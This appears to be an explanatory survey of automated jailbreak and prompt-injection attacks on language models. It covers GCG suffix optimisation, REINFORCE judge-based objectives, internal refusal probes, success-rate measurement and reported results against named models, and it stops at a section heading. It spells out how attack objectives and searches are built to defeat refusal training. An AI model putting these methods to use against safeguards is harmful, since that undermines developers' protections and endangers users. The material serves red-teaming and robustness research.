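# Automated jailbreak optimisation: behavioural objectives and internal probes compared

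## What an automated attack optimises

An automated attack on a language model is a program that searches for inputs that make the model do something its developers trained it not to do. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, then use refusal training to teach them to decline requests that break a usage policy, such as a request for working malware. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply with such a request anyway. *AI jailbreak*, a November 2026 explainer in Business Standard, attributes this weakness to the tension between following instructions and refusing some of them. The model has to help with almost every request and refuse only a few, so it may comply with a harmful request that is disguised.

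In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the model's user, whereas in a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Prompt injection targets agents, which are models that read email, edit files or make payments by calling software tools. The attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows it against its user's intent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a user who wants an email summarised, where the email contains a hidden instruction to send out recent internal messages. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that agents are vulnerable because they receive their developer's instructions and outside data as one combined input.

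### Why testers automate

Developers and outside testers run these attacks themselves to find failures before attackers do, a practice called red teaming. The easiest test is to replay a fixed list of known attacks, but this can badly understate how vulnerable a system is. In January 2025 CAISI reported on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The strongest attack already in the public test suite hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 published defences. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

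Automated attacks do not necessarily outperform human ones. On a subset of their scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human competition collectively succeeded every time. But large-scale human testing is expensive, and testers vary in skill. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an automated red-teaming model and gives scale as the reason for building it. It also reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

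### The search loop

Suppose a developer has trained a cooking assistant to refuse requests for pancake recipes, and a tester wants to know how firmly it refuses. The tester's program starts with a few candidate prompts and sends each one to the assistant. It gives each response a numerical score, keeps the prompts with the best scores, alters them to make new candidates, and repeats the process until a prompt succeeds or the budget runs out. Nasr and colleagues describe this loop as the common structure behind most adaptive attacks. It covers programs that follow gradients (calculations of how a small change to the input would change the score), train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, or breed prompts with a genetic algorithm, as well as people writing prompts by hand.

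Published results often conflate three parts of such an attack. The *search method* produces new candidates. The *objective* is the number used to choose which candidates to keep. The *success test* determines, at the end, whether the attack worked. For the pancake assistant, the search method might swap words at random, the objective might be a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a recipe the answer contains, and the success test might be to have a cook try to make pancakes from the answer.

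Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, pursued one objective with several search methods. They attacked models through the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Let s be the system prompt, x a harmful question, M(s, x) the model's answer and J a judge, here another language model, that scores the danger of an answer from 0 to 1. The objective is to find the s that maximises the average of J(x, M(s, x)) over the questions x. It does not specify how to search for s. The team tried three off-the-shelf prompt optimisers, and on the small open model Qwen 3 8B the average score rose from 0.09 to 0.48, 0.75 or 0.79, depending on the optimiser. A low score can therefore reflect a weak search as much as the model's resistance to attack.

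The same experiment used one judge both to steer the search and to measure its success, and the team checked 25 scored answers by hand. Judged danger clearly rose, but how much real danger rose is less certain, because a search that maximises a judge's score will also find answers the judge overrates. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks manually for this reason. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the judge used while building an attack, the judge that counts successes, and the true criterion, which evaluators can usually only approximate.

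Their notation also separates the model an attacker uses to optimise a prompt from the model on which the prompt's success is measured. If the two differ and the prompt still works, the attack has transferred. Prompts can also transfer between tasks. The attacks that CAISI's red teamers developed in a simulated office workspace also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat environments.

An accurate objective can still serve the tester poorly. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two attack tools against one small model, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful injections. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model retrained on the larger collection was less resistant to new attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared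 with 11 of 40 for the other. Forty tasks is a small test, and the team had picked them for being vulnerable, but the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers' explanation is that a tool tends to reuse a working trick in new words. They therefore added a reward to the objective for working attacks that use a technique the tool has not found before.

### Success rates and query budgets

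The usual summary of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR). The name suggests a share of attacks, but, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it normally means the share of *goals* that the attacker reaches, a goal being one harmful request or one injected task. How many tries the attacker gets per goal then matters enormously. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

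1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a prompt succeeds on 2% of tries, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten independent tries and 87% in a hundred. A paper could report any of these three figures as the attack success rate (ASR), even though the model and the prompt are the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published comparison that gave one method an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% and its rival, GCG, 31%. The first method was credited with breaking a request if any of 392 sampled answers succeeded, whereas GCG was judged on a single answer per request. As a control, the researchers also sent harmful requests with no attack to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model that was hard to jailbreak at the time, and sampled 50 answers to each with increased randomness. At least one answer was judged a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier large evaluation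 of that model had reached 88%, under a somewhat different judge.

Real attempts are rarely independent and equally likely to succeed, so the formula tends to overestimate the success rate over many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Independent attempts with a 4.7% chance each would have reached about 99% after a hundred. The natural explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. If each attempt succeeds 4% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, the average is again 2%, but a hundred attempts break only 49% of tasks instead of the 87% the formula gives.

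Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports both per-attempt and per-scenario success rates. In coding tasks, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of injection attempts succeeded, and in 13 of the 40 scenarios at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts. Either figure alone would give a misleading picture of the model's robustness. The attacking system had practised on the same scenarios, which favours the attacker, but against earlier models, so the figures also depend on how well its attacks transfer to Claude Opus 5.

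The query budget is the number of calls an attack may make to the target model, including those made during the search. It can be large even when the finished prompt works on the first try. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG makes about 256,000 queries to optimise one short suffix. Some testers state the budget in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testing organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models; two broke for under $300 each, and the other two did not break. Other testers fix the number of attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, citing TechCrunch, reports that in Gray Swan's public tracker, prompt injection compromised the most robust model within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and the least robust 94.3% of the time.

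### Four objectives and the access they need

Most automated attacks use one of four kinds of number to guide their search. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of the cooking assistant. For the third row, assume that the assistant can also order groceries but is not allowed to.

| Objective | What it measures | Access it needs | Cooking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a fixed phrase | Probability that the answer opens with chosen words | Token probabilities; weights too if the search uses gradients | Probability of opening with "Here is the recipe" |
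| Judged answer | A judge's score of the whole answer | Text of the answers | How complete the recipe is |
| Executed action | Whether the agent carried out the attacker's task | Outputs and a record of tool calls | Whether an order for flour went out |
| Activation signal | A reading taken inside the model | Activations; weights too if the search uses gradients | How strongly the reading points to a coming refusal |

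The first three are behavioural objectives, computed from what the model says or does, and the activation signal is an internal one. All but the executed action are clearly proxies. A model can open with the right words and then refuse, and a judge can be wrong. A completed action is close to the outcome that matters, and CAISI uses it as its success test, counting an agent as hijacked if it finishes the injected task. But as an objective it gives only a yes or no, so the search can't use it to rank failed attempts.

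An attacker's access to the model determines whether they can use a behavioural objective, an internal probe or both. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box from black-box access. A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and internal states and compute gradients, while a black-box attacker receives either the output with its probabilities or only the finished text. Developers have white-box access to their own models, and anyone has it to a model whose weights are public. *Activation Surgery* (Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) lists ordinary settings for such access, including a personal workstation, a self-hosted server and a research pipeline that logs internal states. An outsider who attacks a closed commercial model cannot read its activations, and would have to optimise on an open model and hope the attack transfers.

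### Activations, probes and the refusal direction

As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns every token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers called activations. A list of d numbers can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space gives each number a weight. With three dimensions, activations of (2, −1, 4) and a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) give a weighted sum of 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.4. A probe is a small classifier that learns such weights from examples, such as the activations from requests that a model refused and requests that it answered, and then predicts whether the model will refuse a new request.

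The refusal direction is a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and also influences whether the model refuses. Jenny and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that a single direction captures much of refusal, and that removing it makes models refuse far less. Later work objected that this account merges detecting harm with refusing. This matters to an attacker because a model might detect that a request is harmful and still comply. A measure of detected harm would then stay high while the attack succeeded.

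A probe can detect a property in a model's activations even if that property has no effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose every refused request in a probe's training examples contained the word "flour". The probe could predict refusals perfectly by detecting that word. A search for prompts that lower the probe's reading would soon drop "flour", but the assistant would still refuse because its refusals depend on pancakes. Testing the probe on more examples of the same kind would not reveal this fault. Researchers could find it by keeping the prompt fixed, changing the activations along the probe's direction while the model runs, and checking whether the model still refuses. They also use a technique called activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to find out which layers a behaviour depends on.

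Even if a direction passes this test, avoiding a refusal does not mean that an attack has succeeded. A prompt that lowers the refusal reading by confusing the model may produce only rambling. Jenny and colleagues sort answers into refusals, unrelated or empty answers, and answers that someone could act on, and they note that many studies count anything other than a refusal as a jailbreak.

### What an internal signal could add

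Even when a tester can see from the model's behaviour whether an attack succeeded, looking inside the model may help, because early in a search there may be no successes to see. Suppose the model flatly refuses three candidate prompts. A judge gives each of them 0, while a refusal reading from inside the model gives 4.4, 4.1 and 2.6, so the search can build on the third. The reading may also save computation, because it is available as soon as the model has processed the prompt, before it writes the answer that a judge would need.

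Like a probe's score, the likelihood of a fixed phrase is a graded number available before the model has written an answer, but it needs no probe. A judge with a fine enough scale may also detect partial compliance that a coarser one misses. The internal signal therefore has to outperform these behavioural objectives at the same query budget, by enough to justify the white-box access it requires. Success has to be measured by a test that uses neither the probe nor the judge that guided the search.

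## Optimising for a fixed opening phrase (GCG)

Most gradient-based jailbreak attacks build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG appends an adversarial suffix to the harmful request, a string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. The search changes the suffix to make the model more likely to open its answer with a fixed phrase agreeing to the request.

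### The loss

Take the cooking assistant from the previous section, which refuses requests for pancake recipes. The attacker fixes a target opening, say "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes". Let x be the request, s the suffix and t₁, …, t_H the tokens of the target. A language model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, so the probability of the whole target is the product of H such probabilities. GCG's loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

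L(s) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x, s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is 0 if the model is certain to open with the target, 0.51 if the target has a probability of 60%, and 2.30 if the probability is 10%. To compute the loss, the program places the target after the prompt and reads the probability of each target token in a single pass through the model.

Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target, but a request has many possible answers, and an answer to one request is useless for another. They chose the opening of a compliant answer instead, because they expected that a model that began by agreeing would go on to comply. The target also has to repeat the request. If it were only the word "Sure", a suffix could make that target likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

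### The search

A program has to swap whole tokens, because it can't change a token slightly the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. A suffix of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 500,000 single swaps, and measuring the loss for each would take a separate run of the model.

GCG uses gradients to decide which token swaps to test. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, and GCG uses the slope of the loss with respect to those numbers to estimate how the loss would change if a different token were put in each position. A single backward pass (a calculation that runs from the model's output back to its input) yields all 500,000 estimates. They are rough because a slope describes the effect of small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. GCG therefore shortlists the swaps with the lowest estimated loss, draws a random sample from the shortlist, and runs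 the model forwards on each sampled swap to get its true loss. It keeps the swap with the lowest true loss and repeats the process.

Suppose the gradient predicts that "lemon" in the third position would lower the loss by 0.4 and "spoon" in the seventh would lower it by 0.3. The forward passes show that "lemon" raises the loss by 0.1 while "spoon" lowers it by 0.2, so GCG keeps "spoon".

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way, but it picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG compares replacements across all positions. This difference had a large effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. With the same number of forward passes per step, GCG's suffix worked on 84% of new requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%.

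Those suffixes were universal, meaning one suffix had to work for many requests. To find one, GCG sums the losses for several requests, each with its own target opening, and looks for token swaps that lower the total. It can also sum losses across several models, which helps the suffix transfer to other models.

### The success rates, then and since

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two kinds of task. In the first, the model had to output an exact string, so the loss directly measured the attacker's goal. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna 7B, an open model with weak safeguards, and on 57% with Llama 2 7B Chat. In the second, the model had to comply with a harmful request. With a separate suffix for each request, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna and 56% to Llama 2.

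The result that drew most attention was that suffixes optimised on small open models also worked on commercial models, which the team could only query. The suffixes succeeded on 86.6% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5, 66% to PaLM 2, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2, all models that are now long out of date. A request counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked. Before the team joined suffixes together, no single suffix succeeded on more than 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 or 34.5% to GPT-4.

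The figures also depend on what counted as success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the original counting procedure and lists the phrases it used. It counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about thirty strings, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". This rule can count a rambling, empty answer as a success, and it counts complete instructions as a failure if they include a warning that the act is illegal.

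Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored GCG's results both with a phrase list and by having GPT-4o judge whether each answer was harmful. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, the success rate was 93.3% by the phrase list and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgement. On Llama 3.2 1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. On GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, the rate by GPT-4o's judgement was only 4.0%, though it was 12.3% for requests to write harmful code. The team attributes the decline to model size. But the three models come from different developers, and the team kept the search short to save computation, so the low rate on GPT-OSS-20B may partly reflect a weak attack.

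Results for a single model vary almost as widely. The original paper reported 56% on Llama 2 7B Chat with one suffix per request, while *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) reported 13%. *AdvPrefix* used 50 requests chosen for being highly harmful, and accepted an answer only if it was complete, on topic and realistic.

GCG has also done worse than a simpler kind of attack when used against agents. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection and tested it on 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker tasks, counting an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's task. On the open model Qwen3 4B, GCG had a success rate of 24.1%, compared with 45.2% for TAP, which uses a language model to rewrite the injection and needs no gradients. The team attributes GCG's weaker result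 to unstable optimisation under a reasonable computing budget. Injections that GCG optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

### Why the opening is a proxy

GCG's loss is computed from the probability that the model says a fixed opening phrase, and it doesn't depend on what the model says next. So although the loss looks like a measure of behaviour, it doesn't directly measure the compliance the attacker wants.

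Suppose prompt A makes the cooking assistant open with "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes" 60% of the time, but only 2% of the answers that open this way contain a recipe. Prompt B produces the opening 10% of the time, and half of those answers contain one. Assume for now that answers with any other opening never do. The chance of getting a recipe is then

A: 0.60 × 0.02 = 1.2%

B: 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

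B is about four times as good as A, but a search that found both would keep A because its loss is lower (0.51 versus 2.30).

If a tenth of the answers that open differently under prompt B also contain a recipe, perhaps starting with "Pancakes are easy to make", B's total chance of producing a recipe rises to 5% + 0.90 × 0.10 = 14%, but its loss is still 2.30. The loss therefore rewards the target opening even when no compliance follows, and it gives no credit for compliance that starts with other words. Zhu and colleagues call such an objective misspecified for the first reason and overconstrained for the second.

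### Models that open with the phrase and do not comply

Thompson and Sklar (2024) found in *FLRT* that Llama 2 and Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, could open with the affirmative phrase and then refuse in the same sentence, so the attack failed even though its loss was near zero. They traced some of these failures to the search, which kept finding suffixes that contained part of the target phrase and led the model to repeat it. This repetition lowered the loss without committing the model to answering the request.

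To see how common such failures are, Zhu and colleagues ran GCG 800 times against four open models and labelled every answer by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Gemma 2, a newer model from Google, rarely refused, but usually opened with the target phrase and then stopped short or wrote something useless. In one example, which a phrase list would have counted as a success, a model answered a request about attacking an aeroplane with sarcastic advice on planting seeds.

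By the same labels, attacks with a lower final loss led to fewer outright refusals, but incomplete and useless answers replaced them, and more than 80% of attacks still failed. Doubling the length of the suffix also lowered the loss, but barely changed the success rate on the three newer models. A better search can't fix this, since the search was already lowering the loss.

A more direct test skips the search. Anyone who runs an open model can write the first words of its answer and let it continue, which is known as prefilling. This guarantees the opening, as if the loss had reached zero. When Zhu and colleagues did this, outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, obtained very different figures. They tried three versions of the opening for each request, counted a success if any of them worked,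 and reached 22% on Gemma 7B, 90% on Llama 3.1 8B and 99% on Qwen3 8B. Some of the gap between the two studies must come from the extra attempts, and some probably comes from a more lenient judge. But the spread across *Sockpuppetting*'s own three models suggests that how good a proxy the opening is depends on the model.

A model can also comply with the wrong request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a test of universal GCG suffixes on two mid-sized Qwen2.5 models. The models gave helpful answers, but about Marvel characters or fitness tips. Their average harmfulness scores were 0.049 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.286 for Llama 3.1 8B. This is close to the failure that Zou and colleagues hoped to prevent by repeating the request in the target.

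Making refusals unlikely, instead of making agreement likely, can fail because the model may refuse in other words. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on Llama 2 whose objective was to lower the probability of a list of refusal messages. The model still refused, but in mock-Shakespearean English. One answer, using "thou" and "thy", called anyone who spied through a neighbour's webcam a scurvy knave. The change of style had made each listed message unlikely, as the objective required. A success test based on the same list would also have missed these refusals.

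### The cost of demanding exact words

The second problem, that the loss gives no credit for other wordings, makes the search harder than necessary. Thompson and Sklar measured how likely Llama 3 8B was to begin its answer to one harmful request with "Here" or "Sure". The probability was about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for "Here" and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for "Sure". Either word could begin a compliant answer, but the first token alone adds 12.4 to the loss for "Here" and 32.5 for "Sure". Much of the optimisation towards "Sure" therefore goes into changing the model's wording. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the effect by shortening "Sure, here" to "Here" in the targets for Llama 3, which lowered the final loss and raised the success rate.

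In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this rigidity also hurts transfer. They reason that many prompts would make a given model comply, and that some of these would work on other models too. A loss that demands exact words restricts the search to prompts that impose an unnatural phrase on one particular model, and those are less likely to work elsewhere. An observation from the original GCG experiments fits this account. As optimisation went on, the loss dropped steeply and then flattened out, while success on other models rose and then began to fall.

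Yang and colleagues identify two needless constraints. The *response pattern constraint* is the gap between the target and the way the model would actually begin a compliant answer. They remove it by stating in the prompt how the answer should begin, so that the target becomes a natural reply. The *token tail constraint* comes from the later tokens of the target. Once the model has begun to comply, it doesn't matter whether it writes "Step 1" in bold or after a blank line, but the loss penalises every departure. They split the sum into an early part and a tail,

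L = −Σ_{i≤m} log p(tᵢ | …) − Σ_{i>m} log p(tᵢ | …),

and optimise only the early part.

To test this, they optimised universal prompts on 20 harmful questions and evaluated them on 200, repeating each experiment three times. They compared these prompts with those from a version of GCG that already used a suitable opening for each source model. They optimised the prompts on Llama 3 8B and tested them on seven other models. The table gives average success rates, as judged by a trained classifier.

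| Objective | On Llama 3 8B itself | Average on seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with adapted opening | 31.5% | 18.4% |
| Only the tail constraint removed | 25.8% | 14.1% |
| Only the pattern constraint removed | 51.0% | 44.8% |
| Both removed | 85.2% | 50.3% |

Results on Llama 3 itself also became more consistent, with the standard deviation across the three runs falling from 27.6 percentage points to 0.3. With Llama 2 as the source model, average transfer rose from 20.5% to 49.9%.

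Most of the gain in transfer came from removing the pattern constraint. This step both makes the target more natural and adds an instruction to the prompt, and the table doesn't separate the two effects. The instruction is probably not enough by itself, since Zou and colleagues succeeded on only 5.7% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 13.1% with GPT-4 when they just told the models how to begin. Transfer also varied widely between target models, from 88% on Vicuna and 72% on GPT-3.5 to 21% on Llama 2, 13.5% on GPT-4 and 11% on Gemma 7B. Yang and colleagues say that transfer to stronger models remains difficult.

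A target closer to the real goal can bring back the same problem. In their agent experiments, Hofer and colleagues had GCG optimise for a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the task, rather than for the exact tool call the attacker wanted. This worked better in a small comparison. A tool call is hard for GCG to force because it is a long string in a strict format, where one wrong character can spoil it.

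### Better targets and other objectives

Choosing the target opening more carefully can improve GCG. In the worked example, the chance of getting a recipe through the target opening was the probability of the opening multiplied by the probability of compliance after it. GCG is designed to raise only the first probability. Zhu and colleagues select openings for each model and request based on both how likely the model is to produce the opening and how often a full answer follows. With the same search and suffix length, this raised GCG's success rate from 12.8% to 54.6% on Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 42% on Gemma 2. The judge that helped select the openings also scored the final answers, which could have inflated the gain, but the team found similar improvements with three other judges.

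Other successors change the target during optimisation or drop it. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) samples answers from the model under attack, targets one with specific and reasonably complete content, and samples again as the suffix changes. Thompson and Sklar fine-tune a copy of the model until it no longer refuses. After forcing the first few tokens, they optimise the prompt so that the original model's word probabilities match the copy's. In a variant, they match activations instead, which makes the objective partly internal. Their attack succeeded on more than 93% of requests to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but they had also strengthened the search, so the success can't be attributed entirely to the new objective. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) removes the target text, on the grounds that a jailbreak needs unsafe content but no particular opening.

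GCG's search has stayed in use longer than its original loss. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) uses a GCG-style optimiser and changes only how it keeps and selects suffixes from several short runs. The search works with any loss that has a gradient, but a judge's verdict on a finished answer doesn't provide one directly, because the model has to pick actual words before the judge can evaluate them. REINFORCE, covered in the next section, is a way around this.

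## Optimising the judged harmfulness of whole answers (REINFORCE)

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, optimise a judge's score of the whole answer. That score has no gradient of its own, so they use REINFORCE, a 1992 reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from scores instead of correct answers. They keep GCG's token-swapping search but change the quantity it optimises.

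### The expected reward

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt gives each possible answer some probability. Let x be the whole prompt, including the suffix, and P(y | x) the probability of answer y. Let R(y) be the judge's score, from 0 for a harmless answer to 1 for a harmful one. Reinforcement learning calls this score the reward, though here only the attacker wants it to be high. The objective is the average reward over all the answers the model might give:

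V(x) = E[R(y)] = Σ_y P(y | x) R(y)

Suppose the cooking assistant has three possible answers to a prompt. It refuses 70% of the time (reward 0), gives vague advice about batter 20% of the time (reward 0.3), and writes out a recipe 10% of the time (reward 0.9). The expected reward is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.15.

If the judge is well calibrated, 0.15 is also the probability of getting a harmful answer, or in this case a usable recipe. Calibration here means that R(y) equals the probability that answer y really is harmful. Substituting that into the formula gives

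V(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) P(harmful | y) = P(harmful | x),

which is the ordinary rule for adding up a probability over separate cases.

This is a demanding assumption. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. A judge can likewise be calibrated on average over ordinary answers and still overrate one unusual kind of answer, which a search for high scores will then make more common.

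For the reward, Geisler and colleagues use the judge from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The judge is a version of Llama 2 13B trained to reply "yes" if an answer carries out the request. The reward compares the probability of "yes" with that of the judge's most likely other reply:

R = p_yes / (p_yes + p_other)

The judge's score exceeds 0.5 exactly when "yes" is the more likely reply. It was nearly always close to 0 or 1, which left few intermediate scores to guide a search. The team therefore had the judge score the first part of each answer as well as the whole, so that a harmful beginning could raise an answer's score.

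### What makes an objective consistent

An objective is consistent if a better score always means a stronger attack. Geisler and colleagues take the term from a 2020 paper by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues on testing defences. GCG's loss is not consistent, because even a perfect optimiser could make the target opening certain and still get a harmless answer.

The expected reward is a consistent objective if the judge is calibrated, because raising it is then the same as raising the probability of harm. If an attack with an inconsistent objective fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have been optimising the wrong quantity. A consistent objective rules out the second explanation, although the search may still have been too weak or too short.

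A consistent objective can still be hard to optimise, as the yes-or-no result of an executed action is.

### Getting a gradient from a score

The judge's score of a given answer doesn't depend on the suffix. What the suffix changes is the probability of each answer, and that probability does have a gradient. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the prompt's tokens,

∇V(x) = Σ_y R(y) ∇P(y | x)

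The sum runs over every possible answer, far too many to compute. But the gradient of a logarithm satisfies ∇log P = ∇P / P, so ∇P can be replaced by P ∇log P:

∇V(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) R(y) ∇log P(y | x) = E[R(y) ∇log P(y | x)]

This is now an average over the model's own answers, which a program can estimate by sampling a few. For each sampled answer, it computes the direction that would make that answer more likely, multiplies it by the answer's reward, and adds up the results. The judge only has to supply a number, whereas an earlier attack by Wichers, Denison and Beirami used a smooth approximation to the choice of words so that gradients could run through the judge as well as the model.

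GCG already computes ∇log P(y | x), where y is its target phrase. The new method computes this gradient for several answers, most of them generated by the model, and weights each gradient by that answer's score.

With so few samples the estimate is noisy. Because rewards are never negative, the formula also pushes up every answer that scores above zero, even a poor one. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from each reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the answer it is applied to, since

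E[b ∇log P(y | x)] = b Σ_y ∇P(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Geisler and colleagues use a leave-one-out baseline, in which each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others. With K answers, the weight of answer i is

wᵢ = R(yᵢ) − (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R(yⱼ)

and the estimated gradient, up to a constant factor, is Σᵢ wᵢ ∇log P(yᵢ | x).

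Suppose the cooking assistant gives four answers to the current prompt:

| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Another refusal | 0 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Ingredients without quantities | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Nearly complete recipe | 0.9 | 0.07 | +0.83 |

The next suffix should make the recipe more likely and the two refusals less likely. It should also make the list of ingredients slightly less likely, even though that answer partly complies, because another answer scored much higher. If the fourth answer had been a third refusal, the list of ingredients would have had a weight of +0.20 and the search would have moved towards it. The search can therefore move towards an answer early on and away from the same answer later.

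When all four answers score the same, every weight is zero and the search has no direction. Geisler and colleagues prevent this by calculating the baselines as if there were one more answer with a low reward. If all the real answers are refusals, they then get small negative weights, and the search tries to make them less likely. If all are harmful, they get positive weights, and the search tries to make them more likely.

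### Where the first harmful answer comes from

At the start of an attack on a well-trained model, nearly every answer is a refusal. If the model complies once in 10,000 tries, an attacker would need to sample 10,000 answers on average to get one that earns a reward. The attacker can still optimise away from refusals, but this doesn't necessarily lead to compliance.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, describe which answers the search needs. Dividing the gradient by V turns it into the gradient of log V:

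∇log V(x) = Σ_y π(y) ∇log P(y | x), where π(y) = P(y | x) R(y) / V(x)

The numbers π(y) form a probability distribution that weights each answer by how likely and how harmful it is. In the first example, the refusal has a π of 0, the vague advice 0.06 / 0.15 = 40% and the recipe 0.09 / 0.15 = 60%, although the model writes the recipe only 10% of the time. Raising the expected reward is thus locally the same as GCG's task of making a target more likely, with targets drawn from π and redrawn as the suffix changes. But sampling from π directly is hard when harmful answers are rare, so an attacker has to get suitable targets some other way.

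Geisler and colleagues use up to four answers at each step. The first is a *seed*, usually GCG's fixed opening, which the model extends into a longer answer. The second is a random sample. The third is the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Once the attack has produced a harmful answer, it adds a fourth, the most likely harmful answer found so far.

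The fixed-opening loss is a special case of this method. The estimate reduces to the gradient of log P for the opening phrase, which GCG follows, when the seed is the only answer, its reward is fixed at 1, and there is no baseline. In this view, GCG estimates the expected reward from the same single answer every time, regardless of what the model would actually generate.

To see what each answer contributes, the team added them one at a time in attacks on Llama 3 8B:

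| Answers used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed opening only (ordinary GCG) | 35% |
| Plus one random answer | 36% |
| Plus the model's extension of the opening | 34% |
| Plus the harmful answer found so far | 56% |
| Plus the greedy answer | 73% |

The random sample, the part closest to the theory, made almost no difference by itself. Most of the gain came from keeping an earlier harmful answer and from including the greedy answer. The gain from the greedy answer may partly reflect the success test, which was applied only to that answer. An attack could do well on that test without making the model's other answers equally harmful.

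One attack that the team traced step by step shows how the parts work together. At step 7, a random answer happened to be harmful, and the program stored it. By step 17 the greedy answer was harmful too, and random answers then became harmful more often. The seed became more likely at first, then less likely once the greedy answer was harmful, and was never very likely. The search used the seed to get started, then followed answers that the model was more likely to give. In some other successful attacks, the model refused in its first sentences but then answered anyway, which a fixed-opening loss would not encourage.

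The formula assumes that answers are sampled according to the model's own probabilities, so mixing in hand-picked answers biases the estimate. Geisler and colleagues also give the original opening a minimum reward, so a low score from the judge can't rule out the seed. And because the baselines change whenever the answers do, losses at different steps aren't strictly comparable. They acknowledge that the loss they compute is therefore not strictly consistent, although they found that it tracked the attack's progress well. The guarantee applies only to the ideal objective, with a calibrated judge and many samples.

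### Results on HarmBench

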